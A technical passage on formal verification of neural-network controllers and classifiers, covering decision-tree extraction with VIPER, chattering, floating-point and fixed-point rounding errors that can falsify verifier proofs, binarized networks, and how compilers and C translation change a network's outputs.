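A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the ball's speed is below 2, and ends at a leaf that specifies an action. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which extracts a tree from a trained neural network. The tree learns to imitate the network during extraction, and only the tree runs afterwards.

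VIPER repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the states it visits. In the first round this is the network, and in later rounds it is the latest tree.
2. Label every recorded state with the action the network would take, and add the results to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a training set from this data, favouring states where a wrong action would be costly.
4. Train a new tree on that set.

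At the end it keeps the tree that performs best in tests.

Running the tree in the first step matters because a tree that makes mistakes reaches states the network would have avoided. Let $V(s)$ be the total reward the network can expect from state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ the reward if it first takes action $a$ and then continues as usual. The tree's total shortfall in reward equals the sum of

$$V(s)-Q(s,\text{tree}(s))$$

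over the states that the tree visits, on average. The weight in the third step is $V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a)$, the cost of the worst possible action.

Agreement with the teacher can therefore be a misleading measure of a controller unless it takes into account how much reward each disagreement loses. Bastani and colleagues give an example in which the best policy walks left along a row of states and steps down just before the end to collect a large reward. A policy that always goes left disagrees with it in only one of the states it visits but earns nothing, while a policy that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere but collects nearly the full reward at the other end.

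The weights also keep the trees small. VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes for a perfect score in the video game Pong, whereas an earlier method without the weights needed 7,967.

### What the solver proved about the trees

| Task | Network's reward | Tree's reward | Nodes in the tree | Result for the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 21 | 21 | 769 | Distance to the nearest input that changes the action, at five states |
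| Simplified Pong | 250 | 250 | 31 | Never loses, after a repair |
| Cart-pole, moving right | 200 | 200 | 3 | The pole stays up for ten steps |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated runner | 4,189 | 4,014 | 9,757 | No property checked |

All four tasks were simulations. The tree matched the network's score on the three simpler tasks and scored 4% lower on the hardest, where Bastani and colleagues did not verify any properties of the tree.

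Computing the distances for Atari Pong took under three seconds per state. Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the same states and timed out on the fifth. Reluplex analysed a different network from the one used to train the tree, so this is only a rough comparison of the two kinds of policy.

In simplified Pong, a wall replaces the opponent and the player loses by missing the ball. The SMT solver Z3 checked whether a ball starting in the top half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps when a decision tree extracted from the original network controls the paddle. If it does, the same argument applies from the ball's new position, so a proof about 40 steps covers a game of any length. Z3 found a starting position near the edge from which the paddle moves back and forth and may miss the ball, although the tree had a perfect score in testing. The original network did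 not fail on this input, so the extraction had introduced the fault.

Bastani and colleagues found that they could fix the problem either by adding a node at the top of the tree that chooses a safer action in that situation or by making the paddle slightly longer. With either change, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses. An engineer can edit a tree by hand because its rules are easy to locate, whereas changing one weight of a neural network can affect its behaviour everywhere.

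The cart-pole result is weaker. The proof rules out a fall only for ten steps from states close to upright, under a linear approximation of the physics, while a full test run lasts 200 steps.

A separate attempt to prove that a cart-pole tree returns to its target failed because neither the tree nor its teacher had that property. Both had perfect scores because the score only required the pole not to fall. Bastani and colleagues then extracted a new tree, with a linear rule at each leaf, from an optimisation-based controller and reported a proof for all states within 0.03 of the target.

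That proof needs one more condition, that the state cannot leave the set it starts in, as with the power converter. They calculate a stable region for the rule in the leaf at the target, then keep the part where the tree uses that leaf. A state could start in this part and move to where the tree applies another rule. Choosing a smaller level set of the Lyapunov function that fits entirely inside the leaf would meet the condition.

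### Steep slopes, jumps and chattering

A substitute can also make a system oscillate when the original would let it settle. The two small networks from the alarm example show how. Let each of them steer a number $x$ by the rule

$$x^{+}=x+1.5\,(0.5-\text{output}).$$

With the tanh network $f$, $x$ moves from 0.76 to 0.95 and then settles near 0.92, where the slope of $f$ is only about 0.75. With the hard tanh network $g$, the resting point is 0.75, where the slope of $g$ is 2, so each step reverses the deviation and doubles it. Starting from 0.76, $x$ ends up alternating permanently between 0.43 and 1.18. A bound on the difference between the two networks' outputs would not reveal this problem, because it does not limit their slopes.

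A tree with a fixed action at each leaf has jumps in its output. If the action on each side of a threshold pushes the state back towards the threshold, the controller keeps switching between the two actions, which engineers call chattering. *Primary frequency regulation in power grids with on-off loads* (2019) describes the same mechanism in electrical devices that switch on and off in response to the grid's frequency. A digital controller can switch at most once per time step, but that may be often enough to wear out a motor or valve. Jaulin and Desrochers (2021), in *Enclosing the Sliding Surfaces of a Controlled Swing*, warn that chattering can damage a system and is hard to spot even in simulation.

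Jumps also make a controller more sensitive to measurement errors. According to *Stability and stabilization*, a stable system with continuous feedback tolerates sufficiently small errors, but this is not guaranteed for discontinuous feedback, where a tiny error near a threshold can select the opposite action. One remedy is to hold each chosen action for a minimum time. The controller then needs memory, so a proof about the tree alone no longer covers the whole controller.

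ReLU networks have an advantage over such trees because their output can bend but doesn't jump. The surrounding program can still introduce a jump. The balancing robot's motors don't respond to small voltages, so the program adds 0.625 volts in the direction of the desired action, and the total voltage jumps by 1.25 volts whenever the action changes sign. The stability proof assumes that the added voltage exactly cancels this dead zone, whose size Detailleur and colleagues knew only to within about 0.1 volts.

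Finite-precision arithmetic can also cause oscillations. *SMT-Based Bounded Model Checking of Fixed-Point Digital Controllers* (2014) gives an example of a digital controller whose numbers wrap around when they become too large. Starting from certain past outputs, it keeps oscillating even with zero input.

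## Proved networks run in floating-point and integer arithmetic

An engineer who runs the verified surrogate no longer has to bound the transfer gap, but the computer still rounds, while the proof assumes exact arithmetic. Rounding errors are tiny in ordinary networks, but they can still make an exact verifier's result false because it includes no margin for them. The engineer can bound the rounding error and prove the property with at least that margin, or run a network in integer arithmetic that the verifier can reproduce exactly.

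### A sum with two answers

A single-precision number has 24 significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to $2^{24}$, or 16,777,216, but only the even ones from there to $2^{25}$. The sum $2^{24}+1$ falls halfway between two representable numbers, and the usual rounding rule picks $2^{24}$. As *No Soundness in the Real World* points out, a computer working from left to right therefore gets

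$$2^{24}+1-2^{24}=0$$

in single precision, but 1 in double precision, which has 53 digits. Reordering the sum also changes the answer. In $2^{24}-2^{24}+1$ the large numbers cancel before the computer adds the 1, so the result is 1 in both formats.

Every neuron computes a weighted sum, often with hundreds of terms. The order in which a program adds these terms depends on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs handled at once. Compilers can also change the order, and on parallel hardware it can vary from run to run.

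Rounding one result to single precision normally changes it by at most one part in $2^{24}$, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. The error matters when large terms nearly cancel, as they do here, or when two classes have almost the same score.

### False claims from an exact verifier

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, gave an early demonstration of how floating-point error can undermine verified networks. They trained small ReLU image classifiers and checked them with MIPVerify, the exact verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. They looked for pairs of images where MIPVerify certified that no permitted change to the first would alter its class, but the running program put the second, a permitted variation of the first, in a different class.

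They searched in three steps:

1. Darken a test image until the verifier only just declares it robust.
2. Have the verifier find the permitted change that brings the network closest to another class.
3. Alter the resulting image at random by up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ per pixel, keeping alterations that bring the program closer to a different answer.

They tried this on 64 images with five ways of computing the network's convolutions, which are layers that apply the same small weighted sum all over an image. The search succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases, and the rate depended heavily on the implementation. It succeeded for 32 of the 64 images with the Winograd algorithm, which is faster but less precise, and for eight with plain matrix multiplication on the same graphics card.

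These figures don't show how often rounding affects ordinary images, because the search moved each image to the edge of what the verifier would accept. They also mix two sources of error, since MIPVerify's solver rounds as well.

An approximate verifier, CROWN, was less vulnerable. It proved 29 of the 32 original digit images robust but none of the darkened ones, so its conservative bounds happened to cover the rounding error. This suggests that engineers could verify a slightly larger region than they need, for instance pixel changes of up to 0.1 for a claim about 0.09999. Jia and Rinard warn that this guarantees nothing unless someone first proves that the extra margin is larger than the rounding error.

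### Theoretical and practical soundness

A verifier that correctly accounts for its own rounding can still be wrong about the deployed program. *No Soundness in the Real World* calls a verifier theoretically sound if its proofs hold for the real-number network, and practically sound if they hold for every output the deployed program can produce.

Interval arithmetic can give bounds that are correct for real numbers but wrong for the program's floating-point result. It carries a lower and an upper bound through each operation, rounding the lower bound down and the upper bound up. Suppose the program computes $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$ in single precision, while the verifier uses the order $2^{24}-2^{24}+1$. Each of the verifier's steps is exact, so it computes the interval [1, 1], but the program returns 0.

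If the verifier follows the program's order, it must round $2^{24}+1$ down to $2^{24}$ for the lower bound and up to $2^{24}+2$ for the upper bound. Subtracting $2^{24}$ gives the interval [0, 2], which contains both the program's answer and the true one.

*No Soundness in the Real World* proves that interval bounds contain the program's output if the verifier uses the program's evaluation order, precision and rounding rule. It also proves that if the verifier uses a different order, there are always some numbers for which the bounds can miss the output. Sorting the terms by size doesn't solve the problem. If the program's order varies from run to run, the verifier has to cover the orders that give the smallest and largest results, and finding those orders is probably NP-hard.

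The same paper tested ten configurations of eight verifiers, including β-CROWN, the basis of the competition winner α,β-CROWN. None was practically sound, because each gave false proofs for at least two of four test networks designed to react to the precision or the evaluation order. One of these networks, running in PyTorch on a graphics card, classified 0.11% of the test images correctly one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten. Such networks don't arise by accident, so the result matters most to anyone verifying a network from an untrusted supplier.

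### Bounding sensitivity and rounding separately

A check can be practically sound even when the evaluation order is unknown, as long as it allows for the worst possible order. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) develops such a check for classifiers.

The starting point is a standard test in real arithmetic. Let $m(x)$ be the margin, meaning the winning class's score minus a rival's. If the margin has Lipschitz constant $L$, moving the input by a distance $d$ changes the margin by at most $Ld$. If $m(x)>L\varepsilon$ for every rival, no input within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$ can change the class. The constants come from the weights and are the same for all inputs, so the test takes milliseconds. It is sound for the real-number network but not exact, because $L$ usually overstates how fast the margin changes near a particular input.

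The test fails for the running program because rounding makes the output jump. Take a program that adds 1 to its input in single precision. For the input $2^{-24}$, the sum lies halfway between two representable numbers and rounds to 1. For the next representable input, which is larger by only $2^{-47}$, it rounds to $1+2^{-23}$. The output has changed $2^{24}$ times as much as the input, although the real function has a slope of 1. As Murray puts it, rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so no Lipschitz constant can describe it. (A computer has only finitely many inputs, so some constant technically exists, but it would be uselessly large.)

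Murray therefore keeps the constant for the real-number network and bounds the rounding separately. Let $\hat m$ be the margin between the program's computed scores. Let $E_{\text{ctr}}$ be a bound on the rounding error in the margin at $x$, and $E_{\text{ball}}$ a bound that holds at every input within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. For any such input $x'$,

$$\begin{aligned}\hat m(x')&\ge m(x')-E_{\text{ball}}\\&\ge m(x)-L\varepsilon-E_{\text{ball}}\\&\ge\hat m(x)-E_{\text{ctr}}-L\varepsilon-E_{\text{ball}}.\end{aligned}$$

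The argument compares the program with the real-number network at $x'$, uses the Lipschitz constant to compare the network's outputs at $x'$ and $x$, and then compares the network with the program at $x$. If the last line is positive for every rival class, the program gives the same class throughout the region.

The bounds on rounding build up layer by layer. If $D_{\ell-1}$ bounds the error that enters layer $\ell$, the error that leaves it is at most

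$$D_\ell=\alpha_\ell D_{\ell-1}+\beta_\ell .$$

Here $\alpha_\ell$ is roughly the largest factor by which the layer's weights can stretch a vector, and $\beta_\ell$ accounts for rounding within the layer. The bound on the transfer gap had the same form, but it started from approximation errors of 0.006 or 0.238 per unit, while this one starts from a relative error of about 6 × 10⁻⁸ per operation.

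The term $\beta_\ell$ rests on a classical result about sums. If $u$ is the largest relative error of one operation, a sum of $n$ products $w_ix_i$ is off by at most

$$\big((1+u)^n-1\big)\sum_i|w_ix_i|,$$

apart from a minute allowance for numbers close to zero. This holds for every evaluation order. For $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$ the absolute values add up to about $2^{25}$, so the bound is about 6. It covers both possible answers, 0 and 1, but it is much wider than the interval [0, 2] from a verifier that knows the order.

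The error bounds assume that no number overflows, so the certifier checks this before each layer. They also assume that the processor rounds each operation separately to the nearest representable number, which may not hold on specialised hardware or with fused operations. Murray checked the mathematics with the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier is an unverified Python program.

### How much rounding matters in ordinary networks

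To see whether rounding alone can produce false certificates, Murray examined an existing certifier that computes with exact fractions and has formally verified code. Any counterexample to its certificates must therefore come from how the network runs, not from the certifier. Jia and Rinard's experiment had mixed these two sources of error.

All three image classifiers tested in single precision had counterexamples, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. The radius is the distance between the two images, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The standard radii for evaluating these classifiers are 0.141 to 0.3. At those radii, a search through images with ordinary 8-bit pixel values found no counterexample. This is strong evidence but not proof, because the search could have missed some. For models with manipulated weights, the certifier issued false certificates at the standard radii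 for 24 to 370 ordinary test images per model.

Murray's own certifier rejected every false certificate in these experiments, but it also rejects some correct ones. The table shows the share of test inputs that the network classified correctly and the certifier proved robust.

| Task | Real arithmetic | Single precision, worst-case bounds | Single precision, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
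| Clothing | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| Small photographs | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |
| Particle physics | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| Handwritten characters, 62 classes | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| Handwritten characters, 47 classes | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |

For the last column, the certifier also ran each network in double precision before deployment. Comparing the two runs shows the actual rounding error at the test input, and the measured activation sizes replace some worst-case estimates.

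The loss on photographs comes from their larger input vectors and smaller radius. Rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers in the calculation, while the allowance for sensitivity, $L\varepsilon$, grows with the radius. On average, the allowance for rounding was 1.09 times the allowance for sensitivity on the photographs, but 0.08 times on the characters. The size of the network doesn't explain the loss, because the 62-class character network has the same hidden layers and lost less than a point.

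Width also matters, but less. On the physics task, widening the hidden layers from 128 to 1,024 units raised the loss from 0.42 to 5.93 percentage points of all test inputs. Using measurements reduced the loss to 1.4 points or less.

The certifier lost no certificates in double precision, so an engineer with a small network and a fast enough processor can avoid the loss by switching to that format. It certified nothing in 16-bit floating point.

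Murray also compared the certifier with GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics cards that can account for rounding. GPUPoly kept only 1.3% to 70% of its real-arithmetic result on four of five image tasks, even though the comparison left out some of the rounding, which improved its results. Murray's certifier kept at least 98.3% on four of the five tasks and 76.6% on the fifth, which used photographs. GPUPoly adds an allowance for rounding error to every product in its analysis, and these allowances compound through the layers.

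The rounding bound could also complete a proof from an exact verifier. If the verifier shows that the real-number margin is at least $M$ everywhere within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, the program's class is certain when $M>E_{\text{ball}}$. The engineer doesn't need $E_{\text{ctr}}$, because the argument no longer starts from the program's output at $x$. This supplies the margin $\eta$ required by the case for running the surrogate, provided the verifier's own rounding hasn't inflated $M$. Murray's experiments cover only the Lipschitz test.

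### Activations that add no rounding

Murray's theory requires the computer to evaluate the activation function exactly, which favours the surrogate. ReLU meets this requirement, and so does hard tanh, which clips its input to the range from −1 to 1. The theory excludes tanh and sigmoid because programs can only approximate them.

The surrogate for the alarm network in the worked example is $g(x)=2H(x)-H(2x)$, where $H$ is hard tanh. The program makes no rounding error on any reading from 0 to 2, even though the transfer gap to the smooth original reaches 0.441. Doubling a binary number is exact unless it overflows. The program then computes $2x-2x$ for readings up to 0.5, $2x-1$ for readings from 0.5 to 1, and $2-1$ for readings from 1 to 2. In the middle range, the format can represent $2x-1$ exactly whenever it can represent $x$. Most networks have weights that aren't powers of two, so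 their weighted sums still round.

The advantage also depends on how the program computes the activation. A verifier may represent hard tanh as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)-1$, but a program that used this formula would introduce rounding error. For $x=10^{-8}$, single precision rounds $x+1$ to 1, and the formula returns 0 instead of $10^{-8}$. Comparing $x$ with −1 and 1 and clipping it avoids this error.

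Many piecewise-linear activations can't be computed exactly. A surrogate made of short chords multiplies its input by a slope and adds a constant, and both steps usually introduce rounding error. Leaky ReLU with a slope of 0.01 usually rounds too, when it multiplies by the slope. An engineer who uses finer pieces to stay close to the smooth original therefore loses exact activations and needs an additional error term for each layer.

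Smooth activations would need such a term too. Murray expects that adding one to the existing bound would be enough, and cites analyses that could provide it. ReLU and hard tanh therefore have the advantage of a simpler proof that already exists, but this advantage would shrink if somebody extended the theory.

### Integers and binarized networks

Whole-number arithmetic avoids the problem of evaluation order. Even single-precision floating point adds whole numbers exactly, in any order, as long as every partial sum stays within $2^{24}$. Jia and Rinard suggest a related remedy for floating-point networks. If all activations are multiples of some $s_0$ and all weights are multiples of some $s_1$, every exact weighted sum is a multiple of $s_0s_1$. If the computed sum is off by less than half of $s_0s_1$, rounding it to the nearest multiple recovers the exact value.

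Integers can still overflow. A signed 8-bit integer ranges from −128 to 127. If a program caps larger results at 127 and works from left to right, it computes 100 + 100 − 100 as 27 but 100 − 100 + 100 as 100. If results wrap around instead, 200 becomes −56, and subtracting 100 wraps back to the correct 100. The verifier has to model the program's overflow rule or prove that no sum leaves the range.

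Binarized networks take whole-number arithmetic to its extreme. Their weights are −1 or 1, or 0 where training has removed a connection, and each hidden unit outputs 0 or 1. Verification becomes a matter of counting. Suppose a unit switches on when $x_1+x_2-x_3\ge1$, where each input is 0 or 1. Since $-x_3$ equals $(1-x_3)-1$, this is the same as

$$x_1+x_2+(1-x_3)\ge2,$$

so the unit is on when at least two of three statements are true: $x_1$ is 1, $x_2$ is 1, $x_3$ is 0. A SAT solver, which decides whether true/false variables can satisfy a set of logical conditions, can work with such statements without any rounding.

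In *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, Jia and Rinard (2020) built a SAT solver that handles these counting conditions directly. They compared their networks' results with published results for real-valued ReLU networks of the same architecture. "Verified" in the table means that the network classified the image correctly and the solver proved that no permitted change would alter the class.

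| Task and largest change per pixel | Binarized: accuracy | Binarized: verified | Real-valued: accuracy | Real-valued: verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | 97.44% | 89.29% | 98.68% | 94.33% |
| Digits, 0.3 | 94.31% | 66.42% | 97.33% | 80.68% |
| Photographs, 2/255 | 46.58% | 26.13% | 61.12% | 45.93% |
| Photographs, 8/255 | 37.75% | 18.93% | 40.45% | 20.27% |

The binarized networks took 0.015 to 0.033 seconds per image to verify, while the real-valued ones took 5 to 66 seconds. The binarized networks were less accurate on every task, and their verified accuracy on photographs with the smaller permitted change was almost 20 points lower. But the real-valued results come from a solver that rounds, so they don't strictly guarantee anything about a running program.

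With a larger architecture, the solver sometimes proved more images for the binarized network than for the real-valued one. On digits with changes of up to 0.3, it proved 77.59% of the images for the binarized network and 59.6% for the real-valued network. It ran out of time on 24.1% of the images for the real-valued network.

Earlier binarized networks were even harder to verify than real-valued ones, so binary arithmetic alone doesn't make verification fast. Jia and Rinard also trained their networks to suit the solver, by removing connections evenly across the layers and penalising high counting thresholds. On the larger digit network, a moderate penalty cut the mean solving time from over 40 minutes to 0.009 seconds but reduced ordinary accuracy from 98.88% to 96.97%. On photographs, the same penalty reduced accuracy from 53.91% to 38.75%.

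A smooth function helped during training, although the finished network never runs it. A unit that jumps from 0 to 1 has no useful slope, so training has to use the slope of another function instead. The solver verified 11.13% of the photographs when training used the slope of hard tanh, 14.70% with the slope of tanh, and 20.08% after tuning how quickly the tanh slope fades.

Replacing a trained tanh network with a binarized one is a much larger change than swapping its activations, and the engineer has to train and test the new network almost from scratch. The program that runs the new network must use the same whole-number thresholds as the verifier. If it calculates them in floating point during each run, rounding can flip the output of a unit whose input is very close to its threshold.

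Binarizing only part of a network may reduce accuracy less than binarizing all of it. In *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks*, Amir, Wu and colleagues (2020) extended the verifier Marabou to networks that combine binarized and ordinary parts. But if the ordinary parts run in floating point, the engineer again has to account for their rounding.

### Choosing the number of bits

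Fixed-point arithmetic, which lies between binary values and floating point, stores a number as an integer with an implicit division by a fixed power of two, so a program needs only integer operations. With $\pi$ digits after the binary point, cutting off the remaining digits changes a number by at most $2^{-\pi}$. This limit is the same for numbers of any size, unlike in floating point, but the engineer must reserve enough digits before the point to prevent overflow.

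*Sound Mixed Fixed-Point Quantization of Neural Networks* (Lohar, Jeangoudoux and colleagues, 2023) presents Aster, a tool that makes these choices automatically. The engineer supplies a ReLU network, the range of each input and the largest acceptable output error. Aster then uses mixed-integer programming to look for an efficient combination of word lengths that provably respects this error. The engineer can therefore choose $\eta$ first, prove the property of the real-number surrogate with that margin, and use Aster to generate a program whose error stays within $\eta$. This bounds the program's distance from the real-number network, so it is not exact verification of the integer program.

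One test network steers a simple car model and has 500 hidden units. For a permitted error of 0.001, Aster optimised it in under 50 seconds, choosing word lengths from 18 to 34 bits. The resulting program needed 27 clock cycles per output on a configurable chip. An earlier tool, Daisy, took more than 2.7 hours to optimise the same network, and its code needed 178 cycles.

Aster found suitable formats for 15 of 18 controllers at a permitted error of 0.001, and for 14 at 0.00001. It failed on three at both levels because the bounds on their intermediate values reached about a billion, which left too few digits for the fraction. One of the three was a vertical collision-avoidance network. After Lohar and colleagues narrowed one of its input ranges from [−133, −129] to [−130, −129], Aster found a solution in 16 seconds. Because Aster relies on cautious estimates, a failure doesn't prove that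 no suitable format exists.

The solver's precision also mattered. Rounding errors in 32-bit fixed-point arithmetic are around $10^{-9}$, but the commercial solvers CPLEX and Gurobi (which MIPVerify uses) tolerate constraint errors of up to $10^{-6}$. Lohar and colleagues therefore used SCIP, a more precise solver.

*Lyapunov-Guided Training for Hardware-Safe Neural Networks Under Fixed-Point Arithmetic* (2026) describes a training method meant to keep a network's internal state inside a safe set, away from values that would overflow. The paper presents the method as a complement to formal proofs and automatic choice of word lengths.

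### The difficulty of verifying the arithmetic that runs

*Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* showed that one version of exact verification for integer networks is PSPACE-hard, which probably makes it much harder than any problem in NP. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, trace the difficulty to how that version states the problem. It allows properties about individual bits and treats the number of bits as part of the input, so a short description can specify extremely long numbers.

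For properties made of linear inequalities, like those in most of the cases above, they prove that verification in finite precision, whether fixed-point or floating-point, is NP-complete, as it is for real-number ReLU networks. The problem is in NP because a counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it with the specified arithmetic and seeing whether the output breaks the property. If the network's numbers already have a fixed format, the problem stays NP-complete even for properties about individual bits.

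Alsmann and colleagues conclude that sound verifiers for such networks are feasible without any asymptotic overhead. Their result describes how the worst case grows with problem size, but practical tools for floating-point programs are still far behind. According to Murray, researchers had tested one tool, based on mixed-integer programming, only on images shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels. Other approaches translate the network into C and use general program verifiers, which solved few of the problems in a benchmark whose largest network has 170,000 parameters.

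## Compilers and C code between the network and the machine

Bounds on rounding error apply to a program that carries out the operations the engineer analysed. A compiler usually generates the program from a description of the network, and it may change the calculation. Running the surrogate does not prevent this, because a compiler can rearrange a ReLU network as freely as a tanh network.

### What a compiler does to a network

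A deep-learning compiler takes a trained network from a framework such as PyTorch and produces machine code for a particular processor. It first works on the network as a graph of operations. It fuses neighbouring operations so that the program reads and writes memory less often, and it folds constants, computing in advance whatever doesn't depend on the input. Then it generates code for each fused operation. It may rearrange loops and spread a sum over parallel units, which changes the order in which the program adds the terms.

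Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, give a small example of fusion and folding:

$$\frac{(0.1x+0.3)-0.1}{\sqrt{1}}\;\longrightarrow\;0.1x+0.2.$$

The left side has the form of a linear layer followed by a normalisation step. The two sides are equal on real numbers but can differ in single precision. For $x=10{,}485{,}760$, the product $0.1x$ rounds to 1,048,576, and neighbouring single-precision numbers of that size are 0.125 apart. The original program adds 0.3 and gets 1,048,576.25 after rounding, then subtracts 0.1 and gets 1,048,576.125. The compiled program adds 0.2 and gets 1,048,576.25. The exact answer is 1,048,576.2, so compilation happened to improve accuracy here.

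Murray's rounding bound holds for any order of summation, so it covers reordering but not folding, which replaces the weights with new ones. An engineer can fold the constants first and then verify the resulting network.

### Equal outputs and equal decisions

Let $M(x)$ be the scores a classifier computes before compilation and $C(x)$ the scores afterwards. Chen and colleagues distinguish three standards for a compiler:

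- **Equal outputs:** $M(x)=C(x)$ for every input.
- **Equal decisions:** the same class has the highest score for every input.
- **Equal decisions on tested inputs:** the classes match on a finite sample.

They measured three compilers (PyTorch's own, Apache TVM and ONNX Runtime) on three image classifiers, each on a CPU and a graphics card. They ran 100 random test images through each of the 18 combinations. The outputs deviated in every combination, so no compiler met the first standard, but the decisions agreed on all the images, so every compiler met the third.

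The paper puts the largest deviations between 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁶. The lower figure looks too small for single precision, in which neighbouring numbers just above 1 are about 10⁻⁷ apart. The published table lists logarithms without stating their base. If they are natural logarithms, the largest deviations ranged from about 0.00001 to 0.0016.

A hundred matching decisions are weak evidence for the second standard. A compiler that changed 3% of all decisions would still match on all hundred about one time in 20. Random images also rarely produce a near tie between the two highest scores, where a change is likely. If compilation moves no score by more than $d$, it can change the decision only where those two scores are within $2d$ of each other.

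Chen and colleagues therefore searched for inputs with nearly tied scores in 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. For 31 of the models, they found inputs on which compilation changed the decision. The other 69 may also have such inputs that the search missed.

If a proof shows that the top two scores stay more than $2d$ apart throughout a region, and compilation changes each score there by at most $d$, the compiled network would choose the same top class throughout the region. But $d$ must be a proven bound, and the largest deviation measured on 100 images does not prove one.

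### A sequential test for disagreement

More testing can at least bound how often the decisions differ. *ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability $p$ that the original and compiled programs disagree on an input drawn at random from a chosen distribution. The engineer sets a threshold $\theta$, a margin $\eta$ and an acceptable error probability $\delta$. The test draws inputs one by one, runs both programs on each, and updates a confidence interval for $p$.

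1. If the upper end of the interval is at most $\theta$, the test accepts the compiled program.
2. If the lower end is above $\theta+\eta$, it rejects the program.
3. If neither happens within a fixed number of draws, the result is inconclusive.

Stopping early saves time, but if the test checks a new 99% interval after every draw, the chance that at least one interval misses the true value grows beyond 1%. Li and colleagues therefore use wider intervals whose error probability covers all the checks together. With $\theta=0.001$ and $\delta=0.01$, a single check after 4,603 draws without a disagreement would be enough to accept. Their sequential test needed a median of 13,312 draws.

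They ran the test on 21 image-classification tasks with two compilers, TorchInductor and TensorRT. For each task they chose 20 images and drew random variations of each, which made 840 checks across the two compilers. At a threshold of 0.001, the test accepted 817, rejected four and was inconclusive on 19. With a 1% error probability per check, the method allows for up to about eight wrong acceptances on average.

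The result depends heavily on the threshold and the inputs. For one classifier of small photographs, tightening the threshold to 0.0001 left one acceptance in 50 checks, and halving the size of the variations restored all 50. The number of images processed together can also matter, because TensorRT selects different code for different batch sizes. When Li and colleagues ran a digit classifier on single images instead of batches of 256, four of 25,088 decisions changed.

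The test is useful for finding compiler bugs. To imitate a constant-folding error, Li and colleagues altered the weights of one layer by 20%. Only one of 1,000 ordinary test predictions changed, but the sequential test rejected the program on 16 of 30 images. They also reproduced a real bug in which a converter used a cruder method of interpolating between pixels than the network specified, and the test rejected that program on all 30 images. A second real bug changed 1,942 of 10,000 ordinary predictions, yet the test accepted the program on three of 30 images because the bug did not affect the variations around those images.

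Passing a statistical test does not extend a proof about the surrogate to the compiled program. Suppose an exact verifier has proved that the surrogate makes a safe decision on every input, and the test has shown that the two programs disagree on at most 0.1% of random inputs. Then, with high confidence, the compiled program is safe on at least 99.9% of such inputs, but it may be unsafe on the rest.

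That share also holds only if the inputs in service follow the distribution used in the test. Even then, a controller making ten decisions a second could disagree with the verified surrogate once every 100 seconds on average. More random samples can lower the bound but never bring it to zero. Running the compiled program on every possible input would do so, and this is feasible for the rounded inputs that Jia and Rinard proposed for collision avoidance.

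### Verifying the C code

Another option is to verify the program's source code. Tools such as onnx2c and keras2c translate a network into plain C, which specifies the additions and multiplications one by one. A software verifier then checks whether any input can make the program violate a property. Because the verifier models the actual number format, it can account for rounding and evaluation order.

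*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tests how well this works. Its benchmark, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, has 912 cases, 450 with true properties and 462 with false ones. They range from single activation functions to whole networks. Eight verifiers each had 15 minutes per case. On average, they gave a correct verdict on 11% of the cases, an incorrect one on 3%, and none on the rest, so more than a fifth of the verdicts were wrong.

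| Type of case | Number of cases | Average share correct | Average share incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single layers with 2 to 10 inputs | 86 | 42% | 4% |
| Activation functions | 57 | 25% | 16% |
| Mathematical functions | 58 | 16% | 14% |
| Four sets of purpose-built networks | 380 | 6–10% | 0–4% |
| Two sets from the neural network verification competition | 331 | 0–3% | 0% |

Results varied widely around the average. CBMC solved the most cases, 371, but also raised 121 false alarms. ESBMC solved 162 without an error. Everyone who wrote the paper works on ESBMC, though they used the public version unchanged. PeSCo made the most serious kind of mistake by declaring ten false properties true. All ten concerned ReLU networks, so piecewise-linear activations don't guarantee a reliable verdict.

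Scale is the main obstacle. On a set of ReLU networks that encode logic puzzles with 5 to 144 variables, ESBMC solved every case with five variables, four of those with eight, and none of the larger ones. Verifiers that work on real numbers handle far larger networks. Progress has also been uneven, as ESBMC's 2025 version solved 231 cases but made ten errors, while the 2026 version made none but solved only 114.

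The benchmark also shows that translation into C can change the answer. Real-number verifiers had found counterexamples for 208 of the competition cases. In two of these, none of the known counterexamples violated the property in the C program, and the researchers dropped both cases. They had no comparable way to check the competition's proofs, so they accepted its "safe" verdicts on trust.

### SoftSign in 32-bit arithmetic

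SoftSign is a curved activation that engineers use as a cheaper replacement for the sigmoid:

$$\mathrm{SoftSign}(x)=\frac{x}{1+|x|}.$$

The program's output never falls as $x$ rises in real arithmetic, but it can fall in single precision. Near 15, neighbouring single-precision numbers are $2^{-20}$ apart, or about one millionth. Above 16 the spacing doubles to $2^{-19}$, so the program often has to round when it adds 1 to the input.

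| Input | Computed value of $1+\lvert x\rvert$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| $15$ | $16$ | 0.93750000 |
| $15+2^{-20}$ | $16$ | 0.93750006 |
| $15+2\times2^{-20}$ | $16+2^{-19}$ | 0.93750000 |
| $15+3\times2^{-20}$ | $16+2\times2^{-19}$ | 0.93749994 |

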